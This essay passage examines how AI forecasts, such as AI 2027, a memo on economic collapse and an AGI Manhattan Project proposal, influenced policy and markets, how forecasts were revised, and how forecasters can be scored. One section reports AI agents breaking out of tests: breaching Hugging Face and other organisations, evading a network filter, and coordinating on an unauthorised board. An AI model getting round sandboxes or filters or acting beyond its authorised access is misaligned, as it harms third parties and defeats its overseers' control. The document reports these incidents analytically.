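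Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes its main arguments. Job postings for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year before, and daily use of AI at work was stable. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, and AI's ability to improve itself won't necessarily make businesses adopt it faster. Mass automation would push up the price of computing, and firms would keep workers wherever AI cost more. Higher productivity also lowers prices, which leaves people with more to spend. Citadel argued that total demand would collapse only if wages collapsed and the owners of capital spent none of their profits.

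The figures on jobs and AI use are weak evidence against a story set in 2028, although they count against the memo's claim that the collapse had already begun. The argument about demand, which Krugman also made, is stronger. He could see a recession happening only if the people and firms who lost out were deep in debt and had to cut their spending sharply, and he saw no evidence that they had that much debt. But the memo describes this happening, with well-paid workers defaulting on mortgages and software companies defaulting on loans. So the dispute is partly about how much debt the losers would have.

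A milder version of the story also has a precedent. Lichtenberg mentions the "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

None of this explains why prices fell on 23 February, because investors can react to a story that makes no economic sense. The memo probably contributed to the fall, especially for the companies it named, but nobody has shown how much.

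### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (November 2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It was the boldest official proposal yet for a government AGI project. Under the plan, Congress would let the government sign long contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and AI equipment would get the top priority rating for defence supplies. The policy analyst Dean Ball explained in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that this rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells.

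The commission's own evidence hardly supports such urgency. The commission reports that China is investing heavily, including an estimated $150 billion of state-led money in semiconductors over ten years, and that leadership in AI could change the balance of power. But it also finds that the United States leads in AI models and total computing power, that the United States and its allies have the advantage in advanced chips, and that China's success in AI is "mixed". These findings could support an argument for defending the American lead, but they aren't evidence of a Chinese dash for AGI.

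Ball could not find the terms "AGI" or "Manhattan Project" anywhere in the roughly 800-page report outside the recommendation. He suspected that some of its authors had added the recommendation because they wanted to see how the public would react. The report's definition of AGI is contradictory, since it includes systems "as good as" people but also says that AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. People running a programme with that goal might not know when they had reached it.

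Two commissioners gave further reasons in public. Jacob Helberg claimed that China was racing towards AGI, as reported in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024). Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide, told a hearing that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024).

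Kuiken also told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea to the other commissioners. He told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to notice it. This is a sensible reason to prepare, since intelligence agencies do miss things. But it would justify a race whatever China was doing, because even a lack of evidence would count as a reason to worry.

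Kuiken didn't mention Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in that interview, but people had good reasons to suspect its influence. The essay came out five months before the recommendation and also called for a government AGI project. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson read it, he thought some general or national-security official would see it and say "This requires action" (Fortune, 2025). Kasten, a commentator on AI policy, thought its themes had reached Trump's speeches and saw its "fingerprints" on statements from the incoming administration.

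There are also good reasons for doubt. The commission says that its chapter draws on a hearing held in February 2024, four months before *Situational Awareness* appeared, as well as on open sources and consultations with experts. The idea of a Manhattan Project for AI is also older than the essay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a programme, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years before the essay made it mainstream, so Kuiken might have picked it up from any of them.

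When one text borrows from another, it often copies details that an independent writer would be unlikely to choose. One of the essay's most distinctive demands is for much tighter security at AI companies. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes the level demanded as the standard of the B-21 bomber. The commission's recommendation lists contracts and supply priorities but includes no measures to protect the companies from spies, which is modest evidence against direct borrowing. The essay may plausibly still have helped by making AGI a respectable subject in Washington, so that a commissioner could propose a crash programme without sounding strange, but that kind of influence is very hard to trace.

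Congress didn't set up the recommended programme. Axios reported in February 2025 that Congress was mainly occupied with its budget bill. There was broad support for competing with China, but little room on the agenda for the proposal.

In November 2025, a year after the recommendation, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his administration called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*). The resemblance is mostly in the name, since the mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within ten years rather than to build AGI first. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects it to the AI Action Plan and to a letter Trump sent his science adviser in March 2025. By July 2026, more than 15 federal agencies were contributing and commitments had passed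 $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Crediting Aschenbrenner or the commission with that money would require showing that the administration wouldn't have funded AI for science anyway.

### Why the companies paused

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work after an incident involving the company's own AI agents. Years of forecasts had rarely led an AI company to do that.

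| Company | Incident | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In July, agents in a security test broke into the AI company Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as it disclosed on 30 July | External cyber tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks |
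| OpenAI | On 20 September, an agent in training got round a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models |

OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported the three breaches, and the Press Trust of India (September 2026) covered OpenAI's account of the September incident.

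These pauses do far better on the test than any scenario does. The companies knew about the incidents before anyone else, they stopped work within weeks, and OpenAI gave the September incident as its reason. Even so, the exact cause isn't certain. The Associated Press (September 2026) connected OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which the company's agents had probed American government websites. Both companies also had reason to fear lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, and a pause can help with all of those, whatever a company's managers believe about AI.

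Anthropic has responded differently to forecasts and to what its models have actually done. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That promise had been based on a forecast of danger. Six months later Anthropic halted some training environments for a few weeks because of things its models had already done. The two decisions aren't strictly comparable, since a halt like this disrupts its work much less than halting development would.

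An incident persuades people partly because they can't easily argue with it. A manager may doubt a forecast that AI agents will escape their restrictions, but not a report that 700 of them joined an attack last month. An incident also shows which filter failed and which team has to fix it, whereas a forecast of catastrophe by 2030 gives no one a specific task. But because incidents are so specific, they also limit what people do in response. The break-in at Hugging Face is strong evidence that agents can get out of a badly secured test, and much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence would wipe out humanity. A company that reacts only to incidents will repair the filters and carry on, and it may have no chance to react if the first serious incident is one humanity can't recover from.

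Forecasts may still have influenced how people understood these events. Kingdon observed that a crisis rarely gets a subject onto the agenda by itself, and more often strengthens a worry people already had. Similarly, the 1973 oil embargo convinced Shell's remaining doubters of what Wack's team had already described.

METR reported that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. *AI 2027* had given OpenAI's staff a description of something similar, and Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a talk at the company in the weeks after publication. In one branch of the scenario, employees catch an AI system working against them and cut off the memory that its copies share. Someone who had read it might have taken the agents' exchanges for an early sign of AI systems working together against people, while someone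 who hadn't might have seen a badly built test, especially since METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation would score them.

We don't know whether the scenario changed anyone's interpretation of the incident. Researchers could find out by asking employees what they thought the incident meant and which scenarios they had read before it, ideally using messages written that week. Without such evidence, the simpler explanation is better. A company whose software has broken into another company will try to stop it, whether or not its employees have read a scenario.

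Forecasts had a more visible effect through rules that companies wrote in advance. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of risk, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls, according to *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026). OpenAI had defined that level when no model had reached it, and it acted on what Astra might be able to do. But less than three weeks earlier, it had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so it isn't clear that the rule alone would have led to the pause.

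### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The test as described so far doesn't work for performative forecasts, because they affect the events they describe. In the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast, from the sociologist Robert Merton in 1948, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail makes depositors withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. A self-defeating forecast helps prevent the event it predicts. For example, if the radio predicts a traffic jam on one road, so many drivers may take another that the jam doesn't happen.

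OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The target is an intention, but people also treat it as a forecast because OpenAI knows more about its own plans than anyone else does. The target could help bring about the result. Managers can assign staff and computing power to meet the date, investors who believe it may provide more money, and rivals may speed up to avoid being left behind.

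A target can have such effects without being met. Counting from September 2026, March 2028 is 18 months away. Imagine that the work would take 30 months if everyone expected it to take 30, and that each month OpenAI takes off the announced date makes people finish half a month sooner. If it announces *f* months, the work then takes

*T* = 30 − 0.5 × (30 − *f*) months.

If OpenAI announced an automated researcher in 18 months (*f* = 18), it would arrive in 24 (*T* = 24). Critics would call the forecast wrong because OpenAI missed its date by six months, but the automated researcher would still arrive six months earlier than it would have without the forecast. In this example, the forecast would be accurate only if OpenAI announced 30 months.

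Now suppose the announcement alarms a government, which halts the work for nine months. The researcher arrives after 33 months, three months later than if OpenAI had said nothing, so the announcement was self-defeating. The same could happen without government involvement if a company rushing to meet a date causes an accident and has to stop.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can, in principle, be correct even if people react to it, as long as the forecaster knows what the reaction will be and allows for it. Nobody knows this for AI forecasts, because the reaction depends on a few governments and companies that are also trying to guess what the others will do.

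If OpenAI meets its March 2028 goal, it will be hard to tell whether it forecast its progress well or worked to make the forecast true. Companies that announced no date are an imperfect comparison, because they will have heard OpenAI's date too. OpenAI also influences what counts as success. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set September 2026 as the goal for an "automated research intern", and on 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had one, using its own definition and measurements. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. An intern may need that much help, but if OpenAI also defines "researcher" and does the measuring, it could meet its 2028 date partly by choosing an easier test, unless it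 publishes the test well before then and lets somebody else run it.

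## What happens to belief when a forecast is revised or proves wrong

OpenAI can work towards its March 2028 date, but *AI 2027* is a scenario whose authors could only wait to see whether events kept pace. Since publication they have moved their forecasts later, then earlier, and have graded the scenario twice.

### How the dates moved

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past forecasts by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published it in January 2026, after several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the destruction of humanity. The table gives both forecasters' median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

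| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024, as drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The last row is approximate because *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) said only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

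The authors' note of November 2025 says that their medians were later than 2027, which was true when they published the scenario. But the lead author, Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, two months before publication. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's dates were similar to that median when the team began writing. So the title matched Kokotajlo's median for most of the time he spent on the scenario.

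Kokotajlo first moved his forecast to 2028 because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how much AI would still have to learn after mastering the standard tests. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July 2025, after the team corrected its timelines model and a METR trial found that programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. In April 2026 both moved their forecasts to earlier dates, mainly because the time horizons METR measures were growing faster than they had assumed. A new coding model also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one.

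In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecast dates only slightly but clarified that they now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is reasonable, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because a missed date will no longer count against the forecaster if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody slowed development. The term means an AI that a company would keep over all its human researchers if it had to choose. The group put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

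### How the authors graded the scenario

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They scored each numerical prediction by how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario was published. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months, until October, which is a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction.

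Lifland and Kokotajlo then averaged the scores within each category and averaged the categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75 or 84 per cent, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They thought computing power mattered less than what AI can do with it, so they used the lower figure.

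The grade can be turned into a date. If something happens *m* months after publication in the scenario, and reality moves at a constant fraction *r* of the scenario's pace, it should happen after

*m* / *r* months.

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or December 2027 to July 2029. The authors expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so they adjusted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

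Some of the scores depend on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80 per cent time horizon was growing roughly on schedule, at 1.04 times the rate in a typical run of the team's model that fits the scenario's dates. But it was growing only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the team's promotional graph, which contained an error.

The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was 17 per cent. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. Suppose the scenario has AI speeding up research by 20 per cent at first and 40 per cent a year later, and the team then decides that the true figures were zero and 20. The speed-up grew by 20 percentage points, as predicted, but it scores zero because it has only reached the scenario's starting point.

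By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used 75 for his own forecast. The estimate rose partly because the group changed its method, dropping its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been surprisingly slow, and for computing power in late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. The group also reported clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026, and the survey used to measure public interest in AI showed no increase. The group graded all these predictions itself but published the spreadsheets behind the grades.

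### The forecast, the title and the publicity

Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that his median forecast was now around 2030. Marcus responded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had been building its policy and economy around a fantasy. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry because he felt he had been deceived.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. The AI Futures Project complained that articles like this compared its old most likely year with a new median, and mistook Lifland's settings on its website for Kokotajlo's view. It also said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. These corrections are fair, but between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI still moved about two and a half years later,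 and Lifland's about three and a half. The Independent's figure was therefore close, though perhaps by luck.

Marcus was right that progress in 2025 fell short of the scenario, as its authors' own grade confirmed. But he also wrote that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", and Kokotajlo's new median doesn't support that. Someone whose median is the end of 2030 could easily think there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI before the term ends in January 2029. Marcus was also making a forecast, with near certainty, and it should be checked as carefully in 2029.

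Krishnan's complaint, as Marcus relays it, is mainly about the title and publicity. Readers who knew the authors' medians had no reason to feel cheated when 2027 began to look too early, but few readers knew them. The authors admit they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently, and they added their explanatory note almost eight months after publication. The subtitle of Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", which would have been a more accurate title, though much less memorable.

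Marcus's claim about national policy concerns how people used the scenario. It is his weakest point, because Vance was already arguing for a race with China before *AI 2027* came out.

### Forecasters who expected too little

People who underestimated AI have had less publicity. In its review of the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI achieved by the summer of 2025.

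| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each question favours the specialists by between two and four to one. All four together are only slightly stronger evidence, because a general surge in AI would raise all the results at once. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to one, would be valid only if the tests were independent.

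*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found a similar pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, but anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have been quite accurate. Todd has long argued that AGI may come by 2030, so this conclusion favours his view, though he said his own forecasts had also been too slow.

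Other reviews show errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters had expected higher benchmark scores for 2025 than AI achieved. A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence found that predictions they had registered in December 2024 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. People can therefore cite the 2025 benchmarks as evidence that forecasters exaggerate AI progress, or cite revenue or the 2022 tournament as evidence that they underestimate it.

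### The alarm of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that AI progress there was moving at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI itself had caused most of the acceleration. Two weeks later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

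Several well-known people changed their forecasts or spoke with new urgency that month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. Christiano saw a reasonable chance that within six months AI would cause a disaster that killed very many people or would overthrow the government. Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

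The AI Futures Project's own model had not predicted this either. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. When something so unlikely happens, forecasters have to doubt the model as well as the dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

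Most of these changes of mind rest on one report, so they don't amount to several independent confirmations. Anthropic also redacted the report's most important evidence because it thought competitors could use it. The people involved know each other well, and Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. It also notes that even in this community, most people expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

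Others think people have changed their minds too much. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He then argued that they show AI speeding up AI research, but not that the resulting systems would soon surpass experts in every other field. People who forecast later dates usually dispute that second claim. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, pointed to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks AI completed in real work were much shorter than the scenario and METR's trend suggest. He used little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, because it had published less.

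Zvi Mowshowitz had almost the opposite complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, so he asked what people had expected METR to find. He still thought some people were now overreacting.

### Why a correct revision can cost credibility

Mowshowitz's complaint follows from the rule that also applied to Yael's estimate of AI risk, which is that a forecaster who expects new evidence to raise her estimate should raise it now. The direction of her future changes should therefore be unpredictable, but the changes can be large.

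The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) derived a test for forecasters who change their minds too much. If a perfectly rational forecaster starts with a probability *p*, the squares of all her changes until the outcome is known should add up, on average, to

*p* × (1 − *p*).

An invented forecaster gives AGI before 2028 a 20 per cent chance, lowers this to 10, then raises it to 50. On average, her squared changes should total 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) by the time the question is resolved. They have already reached 0.17 (0.1² + 0.4²), and the final move from 50 per cent to either 0 or 100 will add another 0.25. One forecaster may exceed the expected total because she had a surprising year, but if a community regularly exceeds it, the community is overreacting to news.

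An audience can't easily run this test, and it has reason to suspect a forecaster who keeps moving the date back, because someone who does so whenever the date gets close can never be proved wrong. Kokotajlo's log partly fits that suspicion, since his median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and still almost five years away in January 2026. But the November 2026 update brought the date much closer, which someone trying to avoid being proved wrong would be unlikely to do.

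Audiences also infer a trend from a revision. In experiments published in 2015, the psychologists Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen found that people who saw experts revise a forecast expected the next revision to go the same way. On this evidence, someone who hears that a forecast for AGI has moved from 2027 to 2030 will probably expect it to move later again, and may add several more years to the new date.

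Admitting uncertainty at the start doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested messages about COVID-19 projections on more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in science in some cases. Playing it down could raise support at first, but reversing a projection later could weaken that gain or reduce trust. A forecaster who wants attention now therefore has a reason to sound confident, but may lose trust if the forecast is later reversed. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because COVID-19 projections came true or failed within weeks.

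There is more research on false alarms, but it is mostly about weather. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. In a 2015 experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, and slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the advice made participants more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

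It can also be right to give a warning even if nothing happens. If a precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is 5 per cent, on average 19 out of 20 warnings given at that probability will look like false alarms. People can learn this from repeated tornado warnings, but they won't see enough transitions to transformative AI to learn it the same way.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists forecasts that failed, such as Herbert Simon's claim in 1965 that machines would do any human work within 20 years. The list is a good reason not to trust a forecast just because the forecaster is famous. But it has no category for forecasts that came true, only for those that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often AI forecasts are wrong. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth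 century. The archive marks this as falsified, but a forecaster who gives events a 55 per cent chance should be wrong about almost half of them.

### Probabilities, logs, fixed questions and bets

A stated probability at least lets others score a forecaster fairly. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines Anthropic's prediction more precisely and puts its chance at about 6 per cent. That forecast scores 0.0036 if the prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true, while a forecast of 60 per cent would score 0.36 if it fails and 0.16 if it comes true. The piece also gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, since a company that says nothing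 can't be proved wrong.

A dated log prevents forecasters from quietly rewriting their past forecasts. The AI Futures Project's log includes embarrassing entries, such as Kokotajlo's 2018 median of about 2070. However, the group reconstructed some of the early dates from other statements, and the log records when people changed their minds much better than why. Lifland twice wrote that he had forgotten why he moved his date in 2024, and guessed that one move came partly from spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Readers would want to know this when the forecast changes, because a change that spreads through a social circle is weaker evidence than one that follows a new result.

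Fixing questions in advance prevents forecasters from choosing the test afterwards, but only if the wording is exact. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which publicly disagreed with *AI 2027*, predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" would happen and AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". After METR's report, people could already argue about whether the second prediction had failed. Precise questions, however, go out of date. The AI Futures Project couldn't register predictions in 2025 for benchmarks that didn't yet exist, and some older benchmarks stop being informative once AI does well on them.

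People who bet on a forecast they don't believe can expect to lose money. On a forum page about the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against AGI arriving soon. He admitted that the bet doesn't suit people who expect doom or utopia soon after AGI, because money would be useless to them by the time they won.

One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose he gives a believer $10,000 now, and the believer repays him in five years if AGI hasn't arrived. If the believer thinks AGI is 50 per cent likely by then and would make the debt irrelevant, and interest is 5 per cent a year, she breaks even by promising

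$10,000 × 1.05⁵ / 0.5 ≈ $25,500.

But a bank would lend her the same amount for a repayment of about $12,800, and she thinks she would escape that debt too if the world changed completely. So she should borrow from the bank first, as the reader conceded, and bet only when ordinary loans become too expensive. Her refusal to bet is therefore weak evidence that she doesn't believe her own forecast. Publishing a probability on a precisely worded question requires no money and works equally well whether she expects doom, utopia or neither.
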